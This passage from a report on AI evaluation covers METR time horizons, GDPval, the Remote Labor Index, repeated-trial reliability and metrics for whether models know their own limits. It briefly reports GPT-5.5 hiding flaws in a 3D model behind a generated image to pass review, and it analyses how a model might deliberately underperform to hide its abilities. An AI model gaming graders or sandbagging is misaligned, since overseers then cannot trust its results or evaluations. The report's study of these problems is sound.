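The largest horizons are now unreliable because METR has too few long tasks to measure them well. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people as long as 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR needs many tasks on either side of the point where success falls to 50% in order to locate it. When a model solves most of the long tasks too, chance results on a few of them can move the estimate by many hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described the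 larger set as nearly saturated. This result is good evidence that Mythos Preview was stronger than Opus 4.5 on these tasks, but it can't support a claim about work that takes a person a week.

### Work samples marked against professionals

A program can mark most of METR's tasks. Much office work can't be marked this way, since there are many ways to write a good report. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Two recent tests use work samples instead and have experts compare the AI's results with a professional's.

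*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. The OpenAI researchers recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document. Each of the 1,320 tasks went through at least three rounds of human review. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

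The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks. An expert in the occupation reads the request and ranks two or more unlabelled products, which takes over an hour per comparison. Each model did every task three times, and three experts graded each result. The score is the share of comparisons in which experts judged the model's product at least as good as the professional's. In the first round, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6%. By April 2026, the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026).

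Several things complicate these numbers. Experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a good part of each verdict reflects taste. They may also have guessed which work came from a model, since OpenAI's models often used dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for the 220 tasks, so later models may have trained on them. Presentation also matters a lot. A prompt telling GPT-5 to check its layouts presumably didn't improve its knowledge of law or accounting, but it raised the model's win rate by five percentage points.

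OpenAI's more recent launch tables don't give this measure. The one for GPT-5.6 uses GDPval-AA, a variant that rates models by their results against each other, using the Elo system from chess. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is 1,748 and GPT-5.5's is 1,494, which on the usual scale means that Sol's work should beat GPT-5.5's about 81% of the time. That win rate doesn't show whether either model is better than professionals. The tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

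Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI systems on 240 projects from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. Reviewers compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether the AI's version satisfies the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

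At the launch of the index, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. Nearly half the failures involved amateurish work, and more than a third were incomplete, with videos cut short or files missing. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026 by the other organisation behind the index, gives rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. (An earlier figure for Fable 5 was 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that reviewers had then evaluated only 218 of its projects.)

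Better models don't account for all of the rise, because the newer agents also had more help. They could spend $50 on each project, or $150 for Fable 5, compared with $30 for earlier agents, and they had a second agent to criticise their drafts. Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is five projects out of 240, which could easily be luck, but Fable 5's lead over both is too large for that. Scale AI also reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two reviewers who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time.

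GPT-5.5 has taken both tests, with very different results:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Requests that professionals wrote from their own work | Projects by freelancers |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Question for graders | Which product is better? | Would a reasonable client accept this in place of the human's? |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

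Much of the gap must come from differences in the kind of work. GDPval's tasks mostly end in documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many freelance projects need 3D models, audio or video that stays consistent across several files. The software around the model also differed. Neither average justifies a general claim such as "GPT-5.5 can do professional work". A law firm would learn more from GDPval's legal tasks than from either average, and an animation studio would learn little from GDPval.

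The Center for AI Safety found that agents' success on the freelance projects stayed level or rose slightly for projects that take people longer. It should have fallen if human time measured difficulty for AI systems in general. The agents still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled musician does quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. METR's time-horizon curve may therefore describe software tasks well without applying to other work.

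Expert graders are slow and expensive, so both teams tried using a model to grade. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other. The grader for the freelance projects did much worse on new models. Its designers had calibrated it to match human verdicts on earlier agents, about 3% of whose projects had passed. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where people passed 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people passed 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 masked the flaws in a crude 3D model of a bathroom by submitting an attractive picture from an image generator. A grader had to open the 3D file to notice, and current agents are bad at operating that sort of software. The automated grader did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing agents but not for deciding whether one is good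 enough to hire.

Both tests give the agent a complete brief and leave out work that requires talking to a client or colleague. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect systems to become more useful as their scores on these tests improve, but argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that a system could take over a whole occupation.

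### Repeated trials

Every score so far is an average, and two agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of attempts. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, independent of its other attempts. Agent B always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the rest. On a benchmark that gives each task one attempt, both will score about 80%. If each task gets eight attempts, Agent A will succeed all eight times on only about 17% of tasks (0.8⁸ ≈ 0.168), while Agent B will do so on 80%.

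Extra attempts help Agent A, which will solve almost any task at least once in eight tries, but not Agent B, which will fail the same fifth of tasks however often it tries.

Real agents fall between the two. The bug-repair agent DeepSWE-preview, for example, succeeded on 34.4% of single attempts. With that success rate, an agent like A would solve about 88% of bugs at least once in five tries and 0.5% all five times, while an agent like B would solve 34.4% by either measure. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times, so it solved some bugs every time, failed on a larger number every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

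Developers often publish only the more flattering of the two repeated measures. SRE-Bench tests whether an agent can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on a single attempt and 99.2% within four, but not what share it solved on all four. If attempts at the same task are independent, that share must be between 60%, the figure for an agent like A, and 88%, the figure for one like B, which is a wide range for someone who needs the agent to work every time. On the same page, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on one attempt and 68.7% within four. An agent like A with the same single-attempt score would have solved 96% within four, so most of Sol's failures were on tasks that it could seldom or never do.

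A few repetitions can expose an unreliable agent, but showing that an agent is reliable takes many more. An agent that succeeds only 69% of the time on a task will succeed eight times in a row about once in twenty tries. An evaluator would need about 300 successes in a row to rule out a success rate below 99% with the usual 95% confidence. Claude Opus 5 costs 32 cents per attempt on simulated office work, so 300 attempts at one task would cost about $96. The cost would be far higher for a freelance project with a budget of $150 per attempt, and nobody has published such a test.

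Running the same prompt 300 times measures only the agent's randomness. An evaluator who wants evidence of competence should use some of the attempts to try reworded requests, different files and different software versions, and count a task as solved only if the agent succeeds on all of them.

The two imaginary agents also differ in how predictable their failures are. Agent B's are entirely predictable, so anyone who learned which tasks it can't do could avoid giving it those tasks, and it could in principle learn to decline them. Agent A has the same 80% chance of success on every attempt, so the best possible forecast is always 80%, and an agent that gave that forecast would know its limits as well as anyone could.

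## How to measure self-knowledge separately from ability

To find out whether an agent knows its limits, a researcher records the agent's estimate of its chance of success on each task in a test, and whether it succeeded. Several scores summarise how well the estimates match the results. The most common ones can also improve when the agent gets better at the tasks, or when the test contains a wider mix of easy and hard tasks, so a good score is not enough to show self-knowledge.

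The estimates have to be for individual tasks. Kruger and Dunning's students each gave one estimate for a whole test. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that a single rating doesn't show whether someone can't tell when they are doing badly or is reluctant to admit it.

### Calibration, discrimination and overconfidence

Overconfidence is the amount by which an agent's average estimated chance of success exceeds its actual success rate. If its estimates for 100 repair jobs average 80% and it completes 60 of them, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

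A well-calibrated agent completes about 70% of the jobs to which it gives a 70% chance of success, about 20% of those to which it gives 20%, and so on. This is a stricter standard than being right on average. Suppose an agent gives an 80% chance to half of its jobs and 40% to the other half, and completes 60% of each half. Its average estimate matches its overall success rate, but it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on the first half and underconfident by 20 on the second.

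The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts the estimates into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and finds the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share of tasks that succeeded. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ⱼ / *N*) × |average estimate in bin *j* − success rate in bin *j*|

Here *n*ⱼ is the number of tasks in bin *j* and *N* is the total. The result depends partly on where the researcher draws the bin boundaries, and language models' ratings often leave most bins nearly empty. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites research in which more than 78% of models' ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers.

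Discrimination is how well the estimates separate the tasks that succeed from those that fail. Its usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, explain it as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. A tie counts as half. For example, suppose an agent estimated its chance of success at 90% and 70% on two tasks it completed, and at 80% and 40% on two it failed. The success has the higher estimate in three of the four possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every success had a higher estimate than every failure.

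(The curve itself shows what would happen at every possible cut-off. For each one, the researcher plots the share of successes with estimates above it against the share of failures above it. The area under the curve equals the probability just described.)

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. It is the average squared difference between the estimate *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

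Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, so lower is better.

### Two agents that each solve half their tasks

Agent C and Agent D each solve half the tasks in a test. Agent C estimates its chance of success at 50% on every task. Agent D estimates 95% on every task it goes on to solve and 85% on every task it goes on to fail.

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
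| Average estimate | 50% | 90% |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 40 points |
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.3625 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score after rescaling | 0.25 | 0 |

Agent D's Brier score is the average of 0.05² for its successes and 0.85² for its failures. Its ECE is higher than its overconfidence because its estimates are 5 points too low on the tasks it solves, which reduces its overconfidence but adds to its ECE.

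Agent C does better on three of the four measures. But Agent D always succeeds after an estimate of 95% and always fails after an estimate of 85%. Someone who noticed this in its records could read 95% as 100% and 85% as 0%, which would make Agent D's forecasts perfect. No such rule can improve Agent C's forecasts, because they are the same for every task.

Fleming and Lau describe a way of splitting the Brier score that makes the difference visible:

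Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

The outcome variance is *c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the share of tasks the agent solves, so it is 0.25 for both agents. Calibration error is like the ECE but with squared gaps. Resolution measures discrimination by how widely success rates vary from one estimate to another. The score is the outcome variance plus calibration error minus resolution, which is 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25 for Agent C and 0.25 + 0.3625 − 0.25 = 0.3625 for Agent D. Rescaling the estimates removes the calibration error but can't create resolution.

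Calibration still matters in practice, because rescaling confidence scores relies on records of similar work, and a rule learned from repairing Python programs may not hold for another language. But discrimination is the better measure of whether an agent has any information about its own limits.

### How ability affects the scores

A stronger agent solves 95% of the tasks and gives an estimate of 95% every time. Its Brier score is 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475, less than a fifth of Agent C's, and its ECE is zero. But its estimates have no discrimination, because they are the same for the tasks it solves and the tasks it fails.

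A weaker agent might estimate an 80% chance of success on half the tasks and 20% on the other half, and solve 80% and 20% of them respectively, which is half the tasks overall. Its AUROC is 0.80, so its estimates are useful for choosing jobs. But its Brier score is 0.16, more than three times as high as the stronger agent's. Ranking the two agents by Brier score would therefore rank them mostly by ability.

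AUROC avoids this mistake because it compares successes with failures regardless of how many there are of each. But ability still affects AUROC through lucky guesses. In a true-or-false quiz, someone who knows nothing will get about half the answers right by luck, and she can't tell which half. Someone who knows more will have fewer lucky guesses among her correct answers, so her confidence can separate right from wrong more cleanly even if she is no better at judging what she knows.

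Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures of how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy. In all three datasets he used to test the effect of task difficulty, AUROC rose substantially as the task became easier. The same seems to happen with language models. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave three models three tasks each, and across the nine combinations AUROC correlated at 0.9 with the model's performance on the task.

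Because models can guess correctly by luck, a higher AUROC for a stronger model is weak evidence of better self-knowledge. This problem is probably smaller for coding agents than for models taking quizzes, since a lucky guess seldom fixes a bug.

### Easy and impossible tasks

Suppose that half the jobs in a test are trivial and half are nearly impossible. An agent completes 95% of the trivial jobs and 5% of the others, and it estimates its chances of success at 95% and 5%. Its AUROC is 0.95. On another test, every job is moderately difficult, and the agent completes half and estimates a 50% chance each time. Its AUROC is 0.5.

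The agent and its overall success rate are the same in both cases. In the first test, the agent only had to recognise that correcting a spelling mistake is easier than rewriting a database engine, which anyone who read the job descriptions could do. Within each kind of job, its estimates don't help distinguish successes from failures.

Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, found a milder form of this effect in a vision experiment. Thirty-one people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast, and a computer kept adjusting the contrast so that each person was right about 71% of the time. Psychologists use this procedure to remove differences in ability, but it also makes some trials easier than others. When Rahnev and Fleming analysed all the trials together, the average AUROC was 0.034 higher than when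 they analysed only the trials at each person's most common contrast level, although people were about equally accurate in both sets.

Tasks within a benchmark usually vary much more in difficulty than these displays did. AUROCs from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and a high one may reflect only that variation.

### Base rates and matched tasks

One remedy for differences in ability is to compare the agent's estimates with a forecast that gives the base rate, the share of tasks it actually solves, every time. The Brier score of this forecast is the outcome variance, *c*(1 − *c*), so the comparison can take this form:

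Skill = 1 − Brier score / *c*(1 − *c*)

The agent that always gives 95% now scores 0, the same as Agent C, and the weaker agent with useful estimates scores 0.36. Agent D scores −0.45 because its estimates are badly calibrated, but it scores 1 if the researcher rescales them first. The researcher should fit the rescaling rule on one set of tasks and compute the score on another, because using the same tasks for both will inflate the score.

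Cacioli uses a measure from information theory that needs no rescaling. It is the share of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that disappears once one knows the model's confidence:

Normalised information = *I*(correct; confidence) / *H*(correct)

*H* is the uncertainty before seeing the agent's confidence, and *I* is how much knowing that confidence reduces the uncertainty. The measure is 0 for Agent C, 1 for Agent D and about 0.28 for the weaker agent with useful estimates.

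Cacioli's own work shows how marking errors can distort such measures. He tested four small models on factual questions and measured their confidence by the probabilities they assigned to their answers. The automatic scorer often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. It missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. In the earlier versions of the paper, Mistral's confidence ranked as the most informative of the four. After Cacioli corrected the marking, it ranked third, and Mistral's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 42.7% to 56.0%.

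Self-knowledge is also harder to measure in strong agents because they rarely fail. If an agent solves 95 out of 100 tasks, its AUROC depends on how it rated the five it failed.

Barkan and colleagues removed differences in the base rate of success through their choice of tasks. In their experiment with offers of programming work, they gave nearly all the models the same jobs, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. Every model therefore had plenty of failures to predict.

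Matching distorts measurements of overconfidence. An agent that solves 80% of a benchmark and estimates an 80% chance of success on every task is perfectly calibrated. But if a researcher picks equal numbers of solved and unsolved tasks, the same estimates will look 30 points too high. Overconfidence is therefore better measured on unselected tasks, as Barkan and colleagues did in a separate experiment with all 1,140 tasks in a programming benchmark.

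Tests with the same success rate can also differ in how hard their individual tasks are. The test made of trivial and impossible jobs has a success rate of exactly 50%, and its AUROC is still 0.95.

### The meta-*d*′ ratio

Psychologists have developed a measure that corrects for ability more directly, but it requires a task with two possible answers. In one of Servajean and Servajean's tasks, for instance, a model had to decide whether someone had removed a "the" from a sentence.

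Suppose that a model reports a missing word in 84% of the sentences that lack one and in 16% of those that are complete. Signal detection theory, a standard theory of such decisions, assumes that each sentence produces some amount of internal evidence that a word is missing. The amounts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for complete sentences and one for incomplete ones, and the model reports a missing word whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"), and it measures ability at the task:

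*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Since 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1, this model has a *d*′ of about 2.

An ideal judge would base its confidence on the same evidence as its answer, and would be more confident the further that evidence was from the threshold. The theory predicts how well such a judge could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If the threshold is midway between the curves, the judge's AUROC would be about 0.66 when *d*′ is 1 and 0.80 when *d*′ is 2. The difference comes entirely from ability, because the judge makes perfect use of its evidence in both cases.

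Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. If the model with a *d*′ of 2 has an AUROC of only 0.66, its meta-*d*′ is about 1. The ratio meta-*d*′/*d*′, which is ideally 1, is then 0.5, so the model's confidence ratings reflect only about half the evidence available to it.

The ratio can reverse a conclusion drawn from AUROC. Servajean and Servajean compared Mistral-Medium-2508, which classified sentences as spoken or written, with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which classified texts as positive or negative. Mistral had the lower AUROC but the higher ratio. It had less evidence to work with but used it better when rating its confidence.

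The ratio depends on the theory's assumptions about the two bell curves. It also can't be applied properly to most of the work people give to agents, such as repair jobs, because that work doesn't involve choosing between two answers. Some researchers have tried to solve this problem by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of item. Cacioli did so in an earlier version of his paper and later withdrew the result. He explains that *d*′ and meta-*d*′ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, so their ratio is close to 1 for any model.

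The correction isn't perfect even for tasks that suit it. Rahnev found that the ratio tends to fall slightly as tasks become easier, so it overcorrects a little. When the same people took the test on different days, the ratio's reliability was only 0.42, even with 400 trials per person. *Measuring metacognitive performance* likewise reports some remaining dependence on ability and poor reliability from one occasion to the next. Mixing difficulties also inflates the ratio, as it does AUROC. In the contrast experiment, Rahnev and Fleming found that the ratio was 0.178 higher when they included all the trials.

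### Comparison with a forecast from difficulty alone

A more widely applicable remedy is to test how well a researcher can predict the agent's results without asking it about itself. The researcher can rate the difficulty of each task and use the agent's results on other tasks to turn the ratings into forecasts. If adding the agent's own estimates doesn't make these forecasts more accurate, the estimates may reflect only how hard the tasks look.

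A task's difficulty can be measured by the share of other systems or people who solve it, or by a judgment of how hard it is, which may come from the model itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes asking a model what percentage of college-educated people would answer a multiple-choice question correctly and, in a separate prompt, how confident it is that it would answer correctly itself. If the two sets of replies predict the model's results equally well, its judgments about itself may only be judgments about the questions. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) examines the same overlap to see whether a model's confidence could serve as an easily obtained measure of how difficult a problem is for solvers in general.

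One way to calculate what the estimates add is a statistic called McFadden's pseudo-*R*²:

Gain = 1 − *L*(difficulty and self-estimate) / *L*(difficulty alone)

*L* is the log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a forecast gave to what happened. In the test with trivial and impossible jobs, the gain is zero because the agent's estimates add no information to the difficulty ratings. Suppose instead that the difficulty ratings alone predict a 50% chance of success on every job, but the agent correctly separates the jobs it has an 80% chance of completing from those with a 20% chance. The gain is then about 0.28.

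Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use this statistic for a related purpose. They asked 12 models to rate, among other things, their confidence after each task, the effort it required and their ability to do it. Adding the effort rating to a forecast based on confidence improved the pseudo-*R*² by up to 0.14. Asking only about confidence may therefore miss some of what a model's reports can show.

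If an agent's estimates predict its success better than difficulty ratings alone, the agent may simply be a better judge of difficulty than whoever made the ratings. Testing whether another model can predict the agent's success equally well helps to rule this out. If the estimates add nothing to the ratings, the agent may still know its limits well, but find the same tasks hard as everyone else does. Its estimates would be just as useful to its owner, but they wouldn't be evidence of knowledge specific to itself.

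### One answer or the chance of success

A model may solve a problem on one try and fail on the next, so Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of calibration. "Response calibration" compares a confidence estimate with whether one particular answer was correct, while "capability calibration" compares it with the model's expected success rate on that query, which is the share of answers that would be correct if the model tried the query indefinitely. "Capability" here is narrower than the ability to succeed under suitable conditions, since it refers to the success rate in one fixed set of conditions.

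Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of repairing a certain bug and gives an estimate of 60%. The squared error is 0.4² = 0.16 if it succeeds and 0.6² = 0.36 if it fails. Over many tries the average is 0.24, which makes the estimate look mediocre even though its error is zero when measured against the expected success rate.

Yang and colleagues prove that the two scores always differ in this way. If μᵢ is the expected success rate on query *i*, then

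capability Brier score = average response Brier score − (1 / *N*) × Σ μᵢ(1 − μᵢ)

The last term is the part of the error caused by randomness in the model's answers. Nobody estimating before the attempt can avoid it, however well they know the model.

If Agent C is like Agent A, with the same chance of success on every task, its constant estimate of 50% is exactly right and its capability Brier score is 0. If it is like Agent B, which always solves the same tasks, its capability Brier score is 0.25. With one attempt per task, both cases give a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.5, so distinguishing them requires repeated attempts.

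The distinction is also useful for predicting whether an agent will solve a problem given several tries. If an agent has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Yang and colleagues used this to predict success within 64 tries on 500 mathematics problems. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on knowing for certain whether a single answer was correct had a mean squared error of 0.154. The error was 0.013 for predictions from a small program trained to estimate the expected success rate from the model's internal activity.

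The estimate a company needs depends on when it has to decide. Before it assigns a repair job, it needs the agent's expected success rate. *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026), a study of models that process sound, likewise connects capability calibration with the decision whether to attempt an answer. Once the agent has produced a patch, the company wants to know whether that patch works. Asking the agent to judge this partly tests its ability to check code rather than its self-knowledge, since a different model or a programmer could judge the same patch.

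### A test of self-knowledge

A test that could show self-knowledge independent of general capability would combine several of these remedies:

1. Choose a few hundred tasks of one kind, such as repairing bugs, and check a sample of the marking by hand. Rate the difficulty of each task from the results of other systems.
2. Ask the agent for its chance of success on each task before it starts, in a separate session from the attempt. Prevent it from solving the task while it makes the estimate. Barkan and colleagues did this for short programming tasks by turning off the models' hidden reasoning.
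3. Have the agent attempt each task about ten times, with the tools and time limit that the question specified, and record its success rate.
4. Use half of the tasks to work out how to rescale the agent's estimates, and to build one forecast from difficulty alone and another from difficulty and the estimates together.
5. Use the other half to measure how much better the combined forecast is. Also calculate AUROC separately for tasks of similar difficulty. Report overconfidence too, using the original estimates.
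6. Repeat the test with systems of different general capability, choosing tasks on which each succeeds about half the time and which vary about equally in difficulty for each.

Ten attempts at each of 300 tasks would cost $960 per system, based on the 32 cents per attempt that Claude Opus 5's simulated office work cost.

If an agent's estimates improve the forecast in step 5, the agent has information about its own chances that the difficulty ratings lack. If this gain differs clearly between systems with similar general capability, or is larger for a weaker system than for a stronger one, general capability can't fully explain it. If the gain always rises with general capability, even on matched tasks, the test can't show whether self-knowledge is a separate ability or simply improves as systems get better at everything else.

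## Experiments in which AI systems predict their own success

Researchers have asked language models to predict their own success since at least 2022. The first experiments used quiz questions, and later ones used programming tasks that take an agent dozens of steps. In most of these experiments, the models' estimates were far too high on average, though often somewhat higher for tasks the model went on to complete than for those it failed. But in recent experiments, some newer models seem to underrate themselves.

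### Quiz questions, football games and sketches

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to estimate, before answering a question, the probability that they would answer it correctly. They called this estimate P(IK), short for "probability that I know". The estimates predicted fairly well which questions the models would get right, but they were less well calibrated on kinds of question that the training hadn't covered.

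Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Repairing a bug takes a long series of file edits, commands and test runs, so an agent has to predict how a whole process will turn out, not just whether it knows one fact, such as the capital of France.

Psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University compared how chatbots and people judged their own performance before and after a task. Over two years, Trent Cash and his colleagues tested successive versions of ChatGPT, Google's Bard (later Gemini), and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. People and chatbots answered trivia questions, predicted the winners of American football games and Academy Awards, and identified hand-drawn sketches. According to Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the study, both groups tended to overestimate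 how well they would do. Afterwards, people partly corrected their estimates. Someone who had expected to get 18 questions right and got 15 would typically put the score at about 16. The chatbots did not correct theirs, and some became more overconfident.

The most extreme case came from the sketches. ChatGPT-4 identified 12.5 out of 20 on average, about as many as people did. Gemini predicted that it would identify 10.03, identified 0.93, and then estimated that it had identified 14.40.

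Those are estimates for a whole set of sketches, so they don't show whether a chatbot could tell which individual answers were wrong. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie, 2024), an earlier report on the football predictions, examined this ability, called discrimination. ChatGPT was well calibrated and people were slightly underconfident, but neither discriminated well between right and wrong answers. The researchers measured discrimination with a correlation called gamma, which is 1 if every right answer received more confidence than every wrong one and 0 if confidence was unrelated to being right. Gamma ranged from .05 to .24. But football results are hard for anyone to predict, so these low values are weak evidence about self-knowledge.

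Moore and Healy found that people tend to overestimate their scores on difficult tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of three models, Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o, varied less with difficulty than people's does. When the researchers told a model to answer as an expert or as a layman, its confidence shifted to fit the stereotype while its accuracy stayed the same. The model's confidence therefore depended on more than its ability.

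### Forecasts for 1,140 programming tasks

The first of three experiments by Barkan and colleagues used BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short tasks in Python. The researchers told each model not to solve the problem yet, warned that a wrong prediction of success would lead to "a very costly mistake", and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. The model attempted the task in a separate run.

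The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families and included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All overestimated their success rates, despite the warning. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't.

To see whether self-knowledge rises with general capability, Barkan and colleagues ordered the models in each family by their average score on four benchmarks. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with every step up in capability, and discrimination appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT models showed neither trend. The Claude models started with poor discrimination, and most still discriminated less well than several Llama and GPT models.

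Barkan and colleagues had expected newer and more capable models to do much better, and their experiment doesn't establish why they didn't. One possible reason is that a stronger model's failures are harder to predict. If a weak model fails on nearly everything that looks difficult, it needs only a rough sense of difficulty to separate its successes from its failures. A strong model completes many of those tasks too, and may fail on details that are easy to overlook in the description, such as an unusual input that the tests check. It would then need a more precise sense of its weaknesses to keep the same AUROC. Another possible reason is that forecasting and programming are different skills, and developers compete on benchmarks that reward only programming.

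### Nine contracts at a dollar each

The second experiment was the one in which models could accept or decline programming work, earning a dollar for each success and losing a dollar for each failure. To give every model a 50% chance on each job, Barkan and colleagues took 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They wrote out every possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks, of which there are 2⁹ = 512, and filled each place with a random task of the right kind. (They had built these sequences before GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5 came out, so for these two models they replaced the tasks that didn't fit.)

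Each sequence became a run of nine contracts. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told whether the code had passed. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in its input, so it could learn from them. The model was instructed to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence and a reason to be more careful.

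The test was easy because each task could be done by either all of the models or none of them. A model could predict its own success just by knowing which tasks are generally hard, so good predictions would have been weak evidence of self-knowledge. Poor predictions are harder to excuse on a test this easy.

GPT-4.1 learned almost nothing from its past results. Its average estimate of its chance of success and the share of contracts it accepted barely changed from the first contract to the ninth, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates somewhat and accepted far fewer contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which was the ideal share. Its profit rose, although it had become no better at telling the two kinds of task apart. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end, although they had become only slightly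 better at telling the tasks apart.

An example shows how a model can earn more without discriminating any better. Suppose that an agent receives 100 offers and can do 50 of the jobs. Its estimates are all 90% or 80%:

| | Estimate of 90% | Estimate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs it can do | 40 | 10 |
| Jobs it can't do | 20 | 30 |

If the agent takes its estimates at face value, it accepts every job, succeeds 50 times, fails 50 times and earns nothing. If it accepts only the jobs it gives a 90% chance of success, it succeeds 40 times, fails 20 times and earns $20. Only the cut-off has changed, and the estimates have an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases. Declining jobs at random wouldn't have helped, because caution raises earnings only when the estimates contain some information about which jobs will succeed. Overconfidence had kept the models from using that information.

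Even after nine contracts, every model's average estimate of its chance of success was above 50%, though it could do only half of the jobs. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, and several smaller models got worse with experience at distinguishing the jobs they could do from those they couldn't.

The models' decisions were fairly consistent. For nearly all contracts, Barkan and colleagues could predict whether a model would accept from whether its estimated chance of success exceeded a threshold, which they allowed to vary with the model's profit so far. When the possible gain and loss are equal, someone indifferent to risk would accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. The models' thresholds were higher, which economists call risk aversion. For example, an agent that accepts only above 80% treats losing a dollar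 as four times as bad as gaining one is good, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models made roughly rational decisions from estimates that were too high.

A model might also set a high threshold because its stated estimates are too high and it adjusts for this when deciding. The instructions encouraged such an adjustment by telling the model to decline anything it wasn't confident about. The experiment can't distinguish risk aversion from discounting of the estimates, so a model's choices may reflect its limits better than the percentages it states.

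Overconfidence would also make it harder for a model to hide its abilities deliberately. Suppose a model can do 60 out of 100 tasks, expects to do 90, including those 60, and aims for a score of 45. It deliberately fails half of the 90 and tries its best on the rest. It will score about 30, because it can't do about a third of the tasks it tries to pass. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot their targets in this way by enough for evaluators to notice.

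### Estimates during a long repair

In the first two experiments, Barkan and colleagues switched off the models' hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that some models write before they reply. In the third, they could leave it on because the tasks were bug repairs from SWE-bench Verified, which an agent can't complete without tools.

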